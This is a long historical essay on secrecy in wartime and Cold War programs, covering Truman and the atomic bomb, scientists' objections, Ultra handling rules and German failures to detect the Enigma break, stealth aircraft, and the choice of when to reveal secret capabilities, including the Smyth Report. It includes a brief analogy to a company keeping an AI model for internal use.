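Historians had questioned the traditional account for decades before Wellerstein's 2025 book. Burr describes two camps. Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin argued that Truman made a real decision, because he chose among different kinds of diplomacy and warfare. Barton Bernstein found that Truman never questioned the assumption that the United States would use the bomb. Robert Norris called Truman's decision one "not to override previous plans", which is close to how Groves had described it.

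Wellerstein goes further and argues that Truman did not understand the plans he left alone. He sets out the main points himself in *What You May Not Know About Truman*:

- Truman probably thought that Hiroshima was a military base rather than a city full of civilians. Stimson had contrasted it with Kyoto so strongly that Truman believed he was choosing a base over a city.
- He learned the truth on 8 August, two days after the attack.
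- He did not know that a second bomb would follow within days, and he had no warning about Nagasaki.
- His order of 10 August was his first well-informed decision about the bomb.

There is good evidence for some of this. On 25 July Truman wrote in his journal that he had told Stimson to aim at "soldiers and sailors" and "not women and children", and that the target would be "a purely military one." On the voyage home from Potsdam he worked on a speech that called Hiroshima a military base, or in earlier drafts a "purely" military one. His confusion about the timing is also plausible. The timetable he saw on 24 July listed one bomb of the tested type for about 6 August and the next for about 24 August. It left out the uranium bomb because that was a different, untested type.

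But Truman may have known more than he wrote in his journal, where he may have recorded what he wished were true. Stimson wrote in his diary for 6 June that he had told Truman he was afraid the Air Force would bomb Japan so thoroughly that the new weapon would not have "a fair background to show its strength." Truman laughed and said he understood, so he probably expected the bomb to hit something like the cities the Air Force was burning.

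Wellerstein acknowledges that most scholars read the journal differently. In his review *The Burden of the Bomb*, former CIA officer Lauder finds the argument about Hiroshima strong. He describes Truman as "deciding without actually choosing", a phrase he adapts from a political scientist's study of the hydrogen bomb. The Truman Library Institute's *2026 Truman Book Award Winner Revisits Truman and the Bomb* (2026) praises the book's "bold and arresting interpretation".

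The case that Truman made no real choice about whether to use the bomb is much stronger than the case that he misunderstood the target. *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein’s The Most Awful Responsibility* (Ross, 2026) quotes a passage from Wellerstein's book that calls the project "essentially self-sustaining". Truman had been president for fifteen weeks when Groves's order went out, and the order would have taken effect if he had done nothing, whether or not he knew that Hiroshima was a city.

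### The scientists who objected

Niels Bohr got closer to the top decision-makers than any other scientist who objected. He had escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and joined the British team. He expected the Soviet Union to build its own bomb, and he wanted Roosevelt and Churchill to tell Stalin about the American one before they used it. He thought that telling Stalin early might create enough trust for the three countries to control the weapon together, whereas surprising him would start an arms race.

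When Bohr met Churchill in May 1944, Churchill spent much of the meeting arguing with Cherwell, and Bohr, who was famously hard to follow, hardly got to his point. Roosevelt gave Bohr more than an hour that August and seemed sympathetic. Three weeks later, in their Hyde Park note, Roosevelt and Churchill rejected Bohr's idea and agreed that someone should look into his activities and make sure he leaked nothing to the Russians. Churchill wrote to Cherwell that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes." Stalin already knew about the bomb from his spies.

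The next protest came from Chicago, where the scientists had finished most of their work and had time to think about its consequences. In June 1945 James Franck led a committee there that included Szilard and Glenn Seaborg, the discoverer of plutonium. The Franck Report, as it became known, predicted that a surprise attack on Japan would set off an arms race, and proposed a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of many countries. Franck took the report to Washington but did not see Stimson. Compton left it at Stimson's office with a covering letter objecting that it ignored the lives that a quick end to the war might save.

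The Interim Committee asked its Scientific Panel for an opinion. In their reply of 16 June, which opens Teaching American History's *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*, the four physicists shared Franck's concern that the first use should help international relations. They could not think of a demonstration likely to end the war, so they recommended military use. They also said they had no special competence in political or military questions. On 21 June the committee confirmed its earlier advice. Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the navy, had second thoughts and wrote on 27 June that Japan should get two or three days' warning. He was the only committee member to dissent in writing, and his dissent did not change the decision.

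Szilard had tried to reach Truman in May, but the White House sent him to Byrnes. According to Szilard, Byrnes worried about getting Congress to fund atomic research after the war if the government had nothing to show for the $2 billion already spent. Szilard then wrote a petition to the president, and he and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed the final version on 17 July. They asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had been told the surrender terms in detail and had refused them, and even then to weigh his moral responsibility first.

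Szilard's colleagues were divided. Compton had 150 of the Chicago scientists polled that month, and 46 percent chose "a military demonstration in Japan", followed by a new chance for Japan to surrender. Some of them may have meant an explosion that killed nobody, and others an attack on a real target. Another 15 percent wanted the bomb used in whatever way would end the war fastest, and 39 percent wanted a demonstration elsewhere or no use at all.

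Szilard sent the petition through official channels, as the Army's rules required. He gave it to Compton, who passed it to Nichols on 24 July. Nichols sent it to Groves on 25 July, the day the War Department issued the bombing order. Groves kept it until 1 August and then sent it to Stimson's office, where an aide filed it. Stimson was away, and Truman probably never saw it. The week's delay was enough to stop the petition, though Groves had not destroyed it or forbidden anyone to sign it. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer had discouraged people from circulating it.

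### The race that Germany was not running

Many of these scientists had joined the project because they feared a German bomb. German leaders had decided in 1942 not to try to build one during the war. British intelligence suspected as much by early 1944, but Groves wanted firmer evidence. He sent a team of scientists and soldiers, code-named Alsos, to follow the Allied armies across Europe. In November 1944 the team found papers in Strasbourg showing that the Germans had not even built a working reactor.

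Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, recalled telling an Army officer that the Americans would not need to use their own bomb now. The officer replied that if they had such a weapon, they would use it.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, asked to leave when he heard late in 1944 that Germany had given up on building a bomb. Security officers confronted him with a file that accused him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, most of which he disproved. He agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was going, and they heard that he was worried about his wife in Poland. He left on Christmas Eve. He is the only scientist known to have left the project because Germany had abandoned its own.

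Rotblat later gave several reasons why the others stayed. Some were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and meant to worry about the future afterwards. A few feared for their careers. Most, he thought, were content to let others decide how to use their work.

The officials had other reasons to continue. Byrnes warned Roosevelt in March 1945 that if the project failed after spending nearly $2 billion, it would face relentless investigation. By then the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford were producing useful amounts of uranium-235 and plutonium, so stopping would have wasted the work just as it produced results. The planners had also expected for months to use the bomb on Japan, so Germany's failure did not affect their plans.

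Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher on catastrophic risks, thinks scientists such as Szilard may have brought nuclear weapons forward by as much as a decade by pressing for a crash program against a rival that was not racing. He argues that secrecy helped keep the mistaken belief in a race alive, because it kept doubters apart and let Groves shut scientists out of decisions about targets and use. He finds the same pattern in the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American analysts expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. In 1961 a new estimate put the number at four, but the government classified it above top secret, so few of the people who had argued for a build-up learned that they had been wrong.

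Belfield is right that Rotblat might have persuaded others to leave, or at least to ask questions, if he had given his real reasons. But for most of the war, American secrecy did little to cause the mistaken fear of a German bomb, because the Americans had no information that would have corrected it. Scientists who knew how good German physics was had good reason to be afraid, and Belfield thinks they were arguably right to act on what they knew. From late 1944, secrecy did keep many people at Los Alamos from learning that there was no German threat. But the program no longer depended on such a threat, and the officials who knew there was none continued it.

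His estimate of a decade is only a guess. It assumes that no government would have paid for such a program in peacetime, but the Soviet Union and Britain both did, though knowing that the American program had succeeded.

### Four codebreakers write to Churchill

Bletchley Park is the best-known case of insiders going over their superiors' heads and getting what they wanted. By the autumn of 1941, the huts that broke Enigma were short of staff. Alan Turing, Gordon Welchman, Hugh Alexander and Stuart Milner-Barry, who ran the work on the German army, air force and navy ciphers, had repeatedly asked for more people. The officials who controlled manpower did not know what Bletchley did, so they saw no reason to put a small, obscure office ahead of the armed forces.

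The four men wrote to Churchill on 21 October, a few weeks after he had visited Bletchley and praised their work. They told him they were losing at least twelve hours a day in finding the naval keys because they were short of about twenty clerks, and that they also needed typists and more women from the navy to operate the bombes. Milner-Barry took the letter to Downing Street himself because they did not trust it to reach Churchill through the usual channels.

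The next day Churchill wrote to his chief military assistant, "Make sure they have all they want on extreme priority," and marked the note "Action this day." Within a month the head of the Secret Intelligence Service, who disliked being bypassed, reported that he was taking every possible measure.

Secrecy had caused the problem, since the codebreakers could not justify their requests to the people who assigned staff. Secrecy also made it easy to solve. Churchill read Ultra every day and already valued it highly, and no other department knew enough to object.

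### Stealth and the A-12

Similarly few people made the decisions about stealth aircraft, but two of them could judge the technology for themselves. Harold Brown, the secretary of defense from 1977, was a physicist who had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory. William Perry, his under secretary for research and engineering, was a mathematician who had founded an electronics company. Perry saw the early test results in 1977 and made stealth one of his highest priorities. Many Air Force officers were less keen on a slow aircraft that carried only two bombs, and they worried that it would take money from conventional fighters.

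Perry chaired a small committee that met regularly with the program's managers and could settle disputes about money or design on the spot. Lockheed received the F-117 contract in November 1978 and first flew the aircraft 31 months later, which was very fast for a new military plane. The arrangement worked because the people with authority looked closely at the program and knew what questions to ask.

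In January 1988, the Navy gave General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas a contract to develop the A-12 Avenger II, a stealthy bomber that would fly from aircraft carriers, at a capped price. Neither company had built a stealth aircraft of this kind. The A-12 was a special access program, so fewer of the Pentagon's usual cost reviewers could examine it.

In April 1990 Dick Cheney, secretary of defense since 1989, finished a review of the Pentagon's main aircraft programs and told Congress that the A-12 was going well. On 1 June the two contractors told the Navy that they would miss the first-flight date by a wide margin, that development would cost more than the ceiling, and that they could not absorb the loss. The aircraft would also fail to meet some of its requirements.

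Chester Paul Beach, a senior Navy lawyer, led an inquiry and reported that November. He found that well before Cheney spoke to Congress, the companies' own monthly figures had shown that they were behind schedule and over budget, and a Navy cost analyst had calculated that they would go far over the ceiling. But the program manager relied on the most optimistic forecasts, which assumed that the companies would suddenly start working much more efficiently. His superiors did not challenge him, and the more pessimistic estimates never reached Cheney.

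Beach concluded that officers throughout the services felt pressure to protect their programs by sounding optimistic, and that the same failure would recur unless the Pentagon solved "this abiding cultural problem". He did not accuse the program manager of lying for personal gain. The Navy removed the manager and censured his immediate superior, and the admiral in charge of naval aircraft retired early. Cheney canceled the A-12 on 7 January 1991. He complained that "no one could tell me how much the program was going to cost". The government had already paid the two companies about $2.7 billion for the aircraft, which never flew.

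Secrecy was probably not the main cause, because managers of unclassified weapons programs often hide bad news too. But it left fewer outsiders who might have noticed the problems, and it may also have made the engineering harder. The companies later claimed in court that the government had withheld what it learned from earlier stealth aircraft. The courts could not examine the claim without exposing military secrets, and the dispute lasted until a settlement in 2014.

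### Which objections got through

Lawrence, Oliphant and the four codebreakers all went around an official in their way and succeeded. They were asking leaders to do more of something those leaders already wanted. Bohr had better access than any of them, meeting privately with both Roosevelt and Churchill, but he wanted the two leaders to change course, and they had him investigated. Szilard's petition and the A-12 cost estimates never reached the person who could have acted on them, so nobody knows whether they would have done any good.

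The size of the request explains part of the difference. Churchill could easily find twenty clerks, and he would lose little if they turned out to be unnecessary. Bohr wanted him to trust Stalin with the existence of the most powerful weapon in the world. A sensible leader might grant the codebreakers' request and refuse Bohr's without being biased against dissent. Historians also remember these cases because they ended dramatically, so the cases cannot show how often quieter objections succeeded.

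Stimson is the main exception, since he asked for Kyoto to be spared, and it was. But he was the cabinet member in charge of the program, and his success only moved one bomb to a different city, without reducing the number of bombs or delaying them. Only Truman interrupted the atomic bombing, and he had to order the halt because, under the instructions of 25 July, the Air Force would otherwise have kept dropping atomic bombs as fast as Groves could supply them.

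## Using broken ciphers without giving the secret away

Unlike the crews who bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, commanders who used Ultra had to hide what they were doing. Each time they sank a supply ship or steered a convoy around a line of waiting U-boats, they gave the Germans a little evidence that someone was reading their messages.

The strength of that evidence depended on what else could explain the event. Suppose the British could find half of all enemy convoys if they had broken the cipher, and a quarter if they had not. Each time they found one, a German analyst should have revised his odds of a break like this:

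new odds = old odds × P(found if broken) ÷ P(found if safe)

With these invented figures, each attack on a convoy doubles the analyst's odds that the cipher is broken. But if he began by putting them at one in a million, ten attacks in a row would raise them only to about one in a thousand. Someone who was sure of his machine could therefore reasonably blame a run of losses on something else. The British could also supply another explanation by letting a convoy's crew see a British aircraft overhead. An attack was then almost as likely with a safe cipher as with a broken one, so the analyst learned very little from it.

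### The handling rules

Harry Hinsley worked at Bletchley Park and later led the official history of British wartime intelligence. In *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (1992), he recalls that Bletchley read a great deal of German traffic during the 1940 fighting in Norway and France, but that commanders got no practical use from it because they lacked secure communications and experience. At first the British disguised decrypts as reports from agents, including an imaginary spy code-named Boniface. This protected the source, but many officers had a low opinion of secret agents and discounted the reports.

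The lasting solution was the special liaison unit, a small team with its own ciphers at each important headquarters. The team deciphered incoming Ultra messages, showed them to the few officers on its list and destroyed them afterwards. The U.S. War Department's *Security Regulations for Special Intelligence* (1944), which the Americans and British agreed on for the Pacific and Asia, describes the mature system.

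Under these rules Ultra rarely went below the headquarters of an army. Even there, only the commander, his deputy and a few senior staff officers could see it, and each had to sign a form after a briefing. An officer who left his post lost access, and his superiors were supposed to keep him away from any job where the enemy might capture him. Nobody could mention Ultra in a war diary, so historians writing before the 1970s described events that Ultra had shaped without being able to say so.

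Junior commanders who had to act on Ultra received it only as an order, which never contained an exact time, place or ship's name known from Ultra alone. They could attack a specific target revealed by Ultra only if reconnaissance or some other measure disguised the source. Officers briefing pilots gave them only details that a reconnaissance flight might have discovered, because a captured pilot might talk. The general principle was that a brief "tactical advantage is not sufficient ground for taking any risk" of exposing the source.

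### Sinking Rommel's supplies

Erwin Rommel's German and Italian army in North Africa depended on ships from Italy. At the end of June 1941 Bletchley broke the machine cipher that the Italians used for messages about this shipping. Bletchley produced 600 decrypts from it that July and 4,000 in July 1942.

The campaign of August 1942 shows how the British used broken ciphers. From 17 August, decrypts revealed Rommel's plan for his next offensive and its approximate date. The British had just resupplied Malta, the island between Italy and Libya from which they attacked his convoys.

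Usually, Bletchley decrypted an Italian message about a ship's movements and sent the result to liaison units in the Mediterranean. A commander cleared to see it then ordered a reconnaissance flight near the ship. The aircraft's crew did not need to know why they were searching there. They reported the ship, and bombers, warships or submarines could then attack. It was just as important that the ship's crew saw the aircraft, because the sighting could explain the attack without revealing that the cipher was broken.

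In the second half of August the British destroyed 33 percent of the cargo sent to Rommel and 41 percent of the fuel. He began his offensive at the end of the month and abandoned it on 2 September, after two days.

Joseph Meyer, in *Der Fall WICHER*, a once-secret article for the US National Security Agency (NSA), judges that reconnaissance sightings did a fairly good job of hiding the role of codebreaking in the attacks on Rommel's supplies. An alert enemy might still have wondered why British reconnaissance succeeded so often. In a well-known story, which may have been embellished, the British once had no time to arrange a sighting, so they radioed their thanks to an imaginary agent in Naples in a cipher they expected the Germans to read.

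### What the German navy concluded

Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats and directed them by radio, suspected more than once that the British were reading his messages. In September 1941 he noticed convoys slipping past his patrol lines. The naval staff told him on 19 September that a break into the cipher "does not come into question", but began an investigation. Nine days later he learned that a British submarine had surprised two U-boats at a remote refueling point in the Cape Verde Islands. He told the staff that the explanation had to be a broken cipher or treason.

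The Naval Submarine League has published a digest of the historian Timothy Mulligan's study of the staff's report, which Dönitz received on 24 October. The staff looked at four suspicious cases:

- The Germans had decoded a British message that gave the positions of U-boats heading for the South Atlantic. The staff answered that the boats had used their radios off Spain, so the British could have located them by direction-finding, which fixes a transmitter's position from the bearings of its signals.
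- The staff thought that the British would have sent more than one submarine to Cape Verde if they had been setting a trap. They noted that one of the U-boats had named the meeting place in a message, but did not draw the obvious conclusion.
- The British had captured a supply ship and a U-boat, U-570, and might have an Enigma machine. The staff believed that both crews had had time to destroy the most important codebooks.
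- Another decoded British message routed ships as if the British knew where U-boats were patrolling. The staff put this down to sightings, direction-finding and good staff work.

Each answer was reasonable, since British direction-finding was excellent and the Allies did have many spies near German ports. But the staff seem to have asked only whether each case had an innocent explanation, when they also needed to ask how likely so many such cases were to occur together. In October 1941, while the staff were finishing the report, all 15 Allied convoys in Mulligan's count evaded the patrol lines. By then the British were reading U-boat messages about 26 hours after the Germans sent them.

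In August 1943 the German navy had stronger evidence that the Allies were reading its messages. Allied forces appeared at every U-boat rendezvous between 3 and 11 August, and this time they had often neglected to arrange a cover story. That month German military intelligence also passed on a report from an agent in the US Navy Department that the Allies were currently reading orders to U-boats. The navy ordered an emergency change of cipher settings but left open whether the cipher itself was broken, "preferring to blame radar and treason", as Meyer puts it.

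German cryptographers knew that Enigma had theoretical weaknesses, but they thought that exploiting them would require special machines or an enormous punched-card operation, and doubted that anyone had built either. Secrecy within the German forces also kept evidence from being shared. In 1939 the army found decrypts in captured Polish papers showing that the Poles had been reading Enigma, but the navy apparently never learned of this. The armed forces' high command did not see the agent's report from Washington.

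In 1944 the navy finally asked a lieutenant named Frowein to study the machine. Within a few months he showed that anyone who could guess 50 letters of a message could recover the machine's settings. He received a decoration for this work. The navy ordered new wheels, but too late to use them.

Meyer challenges the assumption of Allied security officers that the enemy would end any codebreaking success he learned about. The Germans had evidence of such a success from the first weeks of the war, yet they kept using Enigma until the war ended. Meyer is right that suspicion alone did not destroy the source, but the Germans' attempts to guard against traitors and stolen codebooks made Bletchley's work much harder, and one of those attempts nearly stopped it.

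### The blackout of 1942

On 1 February 1942 the Atlantic U-boats began using an Enigma machine with a fourth wheel. The new wheel could sit in any of 26 positions, so Bletchley's bombes had up to 26 times as many settings to test. The Germans also issued a new codebook for short weather reports, whose predictable wording had helped the codebreakers break the cipher. Bletchley could not read the U-boats' main traffic again until December.

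Dönitz's staff wanted a separate cipher for the U-boats, called Triton, because too many naval offices had access to U-boat messages and because the capture of U-570 had worried them. They had not discovered that their existing cipher had been broken. Triton was meant to guard against traitors and thieves, but it also worked against codebreakers.

The blackout ended partly by chance. On 30 October 1942 sailors from HMS *Petard* boarded the sinking U-559 in the Mediterranean and recovered the new weather codebook. Two of them drowned when the submarine went down. With the book, Bletchley found that U-boats sent their weather reports with the fourth wheel in a neutral position, which made the machine equivalent to the old three-wheel one. Once the codebreakers had the day's settings for three wheels, they had to try only 26 positions of the fourth.

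The blackout's effect on shipping losses is hard to measure. From March to June 1941, U-boats sank about 282,000 tons of shipping a month. From July to December, when Bletchley was reading their messages, the average was 120,000 tons. Losses rose sharply in 1942, but for months the U-boats were attacking poorly defended ships along the American coast, where they would have done well even if the Allies had been reading their orders. The comparison is fairer from the autumn, because the U-boats had returned to the convoy routes, and Allied losses there rose hugely. Once Bletchley was reading the cipher again, sinkings fell until the end of February 1943, although more U-boats were at sea.

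### Coventry

*Churchill let Coventry burn to protect his secret intelligence* (McIver, 2002) sets out to refute the story in its title, the most famous one about protecting Ultra. In that story, Churchill learned in advance that the Germans would bomb Coventry on 14 November 1940 and let the city burn rather than risk exposing the source. McIver traces the claim to three books, the earliest of which was *The Ultra Secret*, the 1974 memoir by Frederick Winterbotham, an RAF officer who had organized the liaison units.

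The records contradict the story. A wartime note in The National Archives' *“Moonlight Sonata” and Operation “Cold Water”* describes what the Air Ministry knew. On 11 November the ministry heard that a German prisoner had told his roommate of a colossal raid on Coventry and Birmingham, planned for between the 15th and the 20th. Another source had revealed a huge operation code-named Moonlight Sonata. By the next day, air intelligence believed there were three alternative target areas.

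According to Gilbert (2008), the code name came from Enigma decrypts, which did not reveal the target. Air intelligence listed London, the Thames Valley and the coasts of Kent and Essex as possible targets. Analysts at Bletchley doubted the prisoner's information because the air intelligence liaison officer there had later information pointing to London and the surrounding counties. On the afternoon of 14 November, Churchill was leaving for the country when he read the latest report. He expected an attack on London, so he had his car turn round and spent much of the evening on the Air Ministry roof waiting for it.

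A week before the German raid on Coventry, Churchill ordered more anti-aircraft guns for the city. At three in the morning on the day of the raid, the Air Staff issued orders for countermeasures. When German radio beams showed that Coventry was the target, the RAF sent bombers against the German airfields and fighters over the city, and fire engines came from nearby towns. The raid still killed 507 civilians, by Gilbert's count.

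Gilbert was Churchill's official biographer and wrote this account for a magazine devoted to him, so he may have been sympathetic, but the Air Ministry's note supports him on the main point. Bletchley was also too short of machines to have produced the precise warning in the legend. Ghostbombers, a detailed study of the raid, quotes a complaint from six days after the raid that Bletchley's two improved bombes could not keep up with even the main air force keys. Analysts can fairly be criticized, though, for giving too little weight to a report that named Coventry.

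### Two American scares

The Americans came closer to exposing their own codebreaking. The *Chicago Tribune* story about Midway in June 1942 listed the Japanese ships in such detail that the Navy could trace where the information came from. *Secrecy and Leaks* (Prados, 2017) explains that the story repeated even the mistakes in a secret message sent a week earlier by Admiral Chester Nimitz, the American commander in the Pacific. The reporter, Stanley Johnston, had been traveling home on a Navy transport after surviving the sinking of an aircraft carrier. He said he found the ships' names on a paper on a desk. The Navy had never made him sign a promise to submit his articles for censorship.

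Roosevelt and his navy secretary wanted the leak prosecuted. On 7 August the attorney general announced that a grand jury would hear the case, which gave the leak more publicity than the original article had. Because the Navy would not let its intelligence officers testify, the jurors never learned why the story mattered, and they declined to charge anyone. The government was lucky that the publicity did not alert the Japanese. According to Time's *Magic Was the Word for It*, they never discovered that their code had been broken.

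The 1944 presidential election threatened to expose the secret. Thomas Dewey, the Republican candidate, had heard that the United States had been reading Japanese messages before Pearl Harbor, and General Marshall feared that Dewey would use this against Roosevelt. On 25 September Marshall wrote to Dewey without telling the president. Colonel Carter Clarke, an intelligence officer, delivered the letter by hand.

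Dewey stopped reading when he came to the word "cryptograph". Marshall had asked him to read on only if he would keep the contents to himself, and Dewey would not promise that about things he already knew. He also doubted that a general would write such a letter without Roosevelt's knowledge. HistoryNet reports that Dewey told Clarke the president should be impeached. Marshall sent a second letter two days later. In the NSA's copy (1944), he gave his word that Roosevelt knew nothing about the letter, and asked Dewey to keep secret only what he had not learned elsewhere.

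Marshall then had to reveal a great deal to explain why Dewey should stay silent. Japan was still using the diplomatic cipher it had used before Pearl Harbor, and the Japanese ambassador's reports from Berlin were the Americans' main source on Hitler's intentions. Codebreaking had put the American fleet in the right place at Midway. Marshall also told Dewey that American agents had secretly searched the Japanese embassy in Lisbon without telling the codebreakers. Japan changed its military attachés' code as a result, and more than a year later the Americans still could not read the new one.

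Dewey said nothing in public and lost the election. His silence kept voters from learning a fact relevant to Roosevelt's record, but that fact would have misled many of them because, by Marshall's account, the decrypts had not mentioned Hawaii until it was too late. In December 1945, a congressional committee on Pearl Harbor published the letters over Marshall's objections. According to Time, this was how the Germans first learned that the Allies had read their codes. Even so, the British government kept silent about Ultra until 1974.

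### Capabilities that give themselves away

The Allies could use Ultra without revealing it because the enemy saw only its effects, such as sunken ships, which could have had many other causes. Using the atomic bomb revealed it, since nobody could mistake Hiroshima for an ordinary raid. But unlike Ultra, the bomb did not need secrecy to work, so the Americans lost little of its military value by revealing it.

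Stealth aircraft were an intermediate case. An F-117 might attack at night without anyone seeing it, but a successful raid would show that something had got past the radars, and a crash could let the Soviet Union obtain the wreckage. The Air Force had F-117s ready for combat from October 1983 but first used them in combat in Panama in December 1989, a year after publicly acknowledging the aircraft.

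In April 1986, the United States bombed Libya with F-111s flying from Britain and Navy and Marine aircraft from carriers. The Aviationist's *On This Day in 1986, Operation El Dorado Canyon* (2020) describes a well-developed plan to use the F-117 instead, which commanders dropped at the last moment, partly to avoid risking the secret aircraft. Defense Media Network confirms that commanders dropped such a plan but gives no reason. Both are later, secondary accounts, and commanders may also have preferred the F-111 for its long range.

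The evidence is firmer that secrecy restricted the F-117 more generally. Luftfahrt-History's *F-117 Nighthawk Stealth Fighter* reprints the Air Force's announcement of November 1988, which said that with disclosure the aircraft "can now be fully integrated into operational plans". The Air Force had owned the aircraft for five years, but until then its planners could not fully count on it.

An AI model that a company used only for its own research would be closer to Ultra than to the bomb. Outsiders might notice the company's unusually fast progress, but could attribute it to talented staff or more computing power. If the company used the model for something nobody else could do, the result would be harder to explain that way.

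### How far Ultra shortened the war

Hinsley rejected the claim that Ultra won the war. Britain had survived until the summer of 1941 with little help from it, and he thought the Allies would have won anyway once the Soviet Union and the United States were fighting Germany. He argued instead that Ultra shortened the war. Without it, he reasoned, Rommel would have taken Egypt in 1942, and the Allies would have needed at least another year to clear North Africa. U-boats would also have sunk so many ships that the Allies could not have invaded France in 1944. By 1945 Germany would have had stronger coastal defenses, jet aircraft and better submarines, so the invasion might have had to wait until 1946.

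Hinsley's estimates of Ultra's effect varied. In a Cambridge talk, Hinsley (1993) said that Ultra had shortened the war by at least two years and probably by four. The British Academy's memoir, *Hinsley, Francis Harry, 1918-1998*, gives a lower estimate of "certainly one year" and perhaps as much as two.

Other historians have doubted parts of this argument. Clay Blair, in his history of the U-boat war, argued that the U-boats never came close to cutting Britain's supply line, noting that the great majority of ships in Atlantic convoys arrived safely. If he is right, losing Ultra would have delayed the invasion by less than Hinsley supposed. John Keegan, in *Intelligence in War*, stressed that knowing the enemy's plans is useless without the strength to act on them. In May 1941 the British had full details of the German plan to invade Crete and still lost the island, although Hinsley credits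 Ultra with making the victory very costly for Germany. Hinsley also acknowledged that long-range aircraft, better radar and more escorts were essential to defeating the U-boats in 1943.

Hinsley himself raised a further problem with the longer estimates but did not try to resolve it. If Germany had still been fighting in August 1945, the Americans would have had atomic bombs to use against it. The Soviet army, which had been driving the Germans back since 1943, might have reached Berlin without an invasion of France. The Allies would also have changed their plans, perhaps by moving ships from the Pacific or building more escorts. A year is a plausible guess under these conditions, but four years would require Germany to hold out until 1949 against the Soviet army and a growing number of atomic bombs.

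## Choosing when to reveal

The United States published a technical account of the atomic bomb six days after Hiroshima, but Britain kept Ultra secret for 29 years after Germany surrendered. Neither government had a wartime enemy left to surprise, so the difference needs another explanation.

When a government reveals a secret capability, rivals may become more cautious, legislators may vote more money, and the people responsible can take credit. Officials can also announce exactly which facts are public, which makes the rest easier to guard. But a rival who learns of the capability can start copying it or looking for a way to defeat it.

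### When a secret weapon is worth showing

*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), by the political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long, begins with the film *Dr. Strangelove*. In the film, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks the country. The machine works, but it deters nobody because the Soviets have not yet told anyone about it. Green and Long think real governments have a harder version of this problem, because many modern capabilities stop working once the enemy understands them. These capabilities, which they call clandestine, typically exploit a weakness that the enemy could fix if he knew about it. Germany, for example, could have changed its ciphers if it had known the Allies were reading them.

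The holder of such a capability could claim to have it, but the enemy would probably suspect a bluff. Proof would be more convincing, but might show the enemy what to fix. Yet *Conceal or Reveal?* points out that if the holder says nothing, rivals will be "unaware of, and unimpressed by, the real balance of power."

Earlier scholars mostly concluded that governments should keep quiet. In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), Green and Long argue that this advice suits a crisis or a war better than a long peacetime rivalry, in which a government has years to profit from looking strong. They expect a government to reveal a clandestine capability more readily under two conditions:

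- **It has a substitute.** If the enemy closes off one method, the government can get much the same result in another way.
- **The enemy will respond slowly or badly.** The fix may be expensive, or the organization that has to make it may resist change.

Their clearest example of concealment is CANOPY WING, an alleged American program of the early 1980s to disrupt the Soviet system for commanding nuclear forces. The Americans had strong reason to hide it because it was hard to replace and the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily. Their example of disclosure is from 1983, when the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner and the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio conversations to show that Moscow was lying about it. Disclosure was less risky in this case because the Americans had other ways of listening and the Soviet air defense forces were unlikely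 to overhaul their communications quickly.

The main case in the 2020 article is the American effort to track Soviet missile submarines. In the 1960s the US Navy was very successful at following them but kept this secret, fearing that the Soviets would build quieter submarines if they found out. A spy ring later told the Soviets, who then built quieter submarines, and the Navy needed years to recover some of the tracking ability it had lost.

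Green and Long also suggest that a country can avoid the choice by revealing what a capability can do while lying about how it works. They think the United States did this with stealth in the 1980s, by feeding Soviet intelligence misleading technical information. But deception can also mislead people at home. *Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken 2020) describes a June 1984 missile defense test in which an interceptor appeared to find and destroy its target unaided. The Pentagon had illuminated the target to make it easier to find. The test was part of a scheme to fool the Soviet Union, but it also misled Congress, which was paying for missile defense, about how well the technology worked.

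The theory is plausible but hard to test. Much of the evidence is still classified, and some of the best examples depend on weak sources: East German intelligence for CANOPY WING, and a CIA official's own claims for the stealth deception. Holmes (2020), reviewing the 2020 article in *Article Review 145*, adds that concealment has a practical drawback, because forces that cannot practice with a weapon under realistic conditions will use it badly. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence*, debate the risk that a revealed technology will spread.

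A larger problem is that Green and Long mostly treat the choice as one government's move against another. Mahnken describes competing interests inside a government. Program managers want publicity because it brings funding, security officers want silence, and commanders want to train with the weapon and still surprise the enemy. The theory can explain why Britain hid Ultra during the war, since Ultra had no substitute and Germany could have countered it easily. It is less helpful for the disclosures that follow, because their most important audiences were often at home.

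### The Smyth Report

The idea of a public report on the bomb came from scientists. Henry Smyth, the Princeton physicist who wrote it, recalls in *Publication of the "Smyth Report"* (1962) that he discussed it with Compton and Conant in the fall of 1943. He received the assignment in March 1944, after they had brought in Bush and Groves, but nobody promised him that the government would ever publish the report.

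The scientists and the security officers both wanted the report, but for opposite reasons. Smyth wrote in his preface that "the ultimate responsibility for our nation's policy rests on its citizens", who could carry it out wisely only if they were informed. Groves wanted to limit what people said. Reporters would question tens of thousands of workers once the bomb had exploded, and he could not silence them all, but an official account would tell the workers what they could safely repeat. It came with a warning, quoted by the physicist Frank von Hippel, that threatened anyone who disclosed or obtained more information with "severe penalties under the Espionage Act."

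Groves, Smyth and Richard Tolman, a physicist who advised Groves, therefore had to write the first rules for declassifying nuclear information. To be released, a fact had to help readers understand the project or be of real use to American scientists. Unless it had no real bearing on making bombs, it also had to be something that competent scientists elsewhere already knew, could guess from the news that the bomb worked, or could discover within a year with a group of no more than 15 people in a good college laboratory. Tolman then checked the final draft paragraph by paragraph.

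These rules favored well-known physics over lesser-known chemistry and engineering, so readers got the impression that physicists had built the bomb almost by themselves. Smyth left out implosion and the material of the barriers used to separate uranium at Oak Ridge. He did explain which methods of making bomb fuel had succeeded, because Groves thought newspapers would soon work that out. Critics at the time objected that this was the most useful thing a rival could learn. A country that knew which methods worked could avoid the dead ends and find the details itself.

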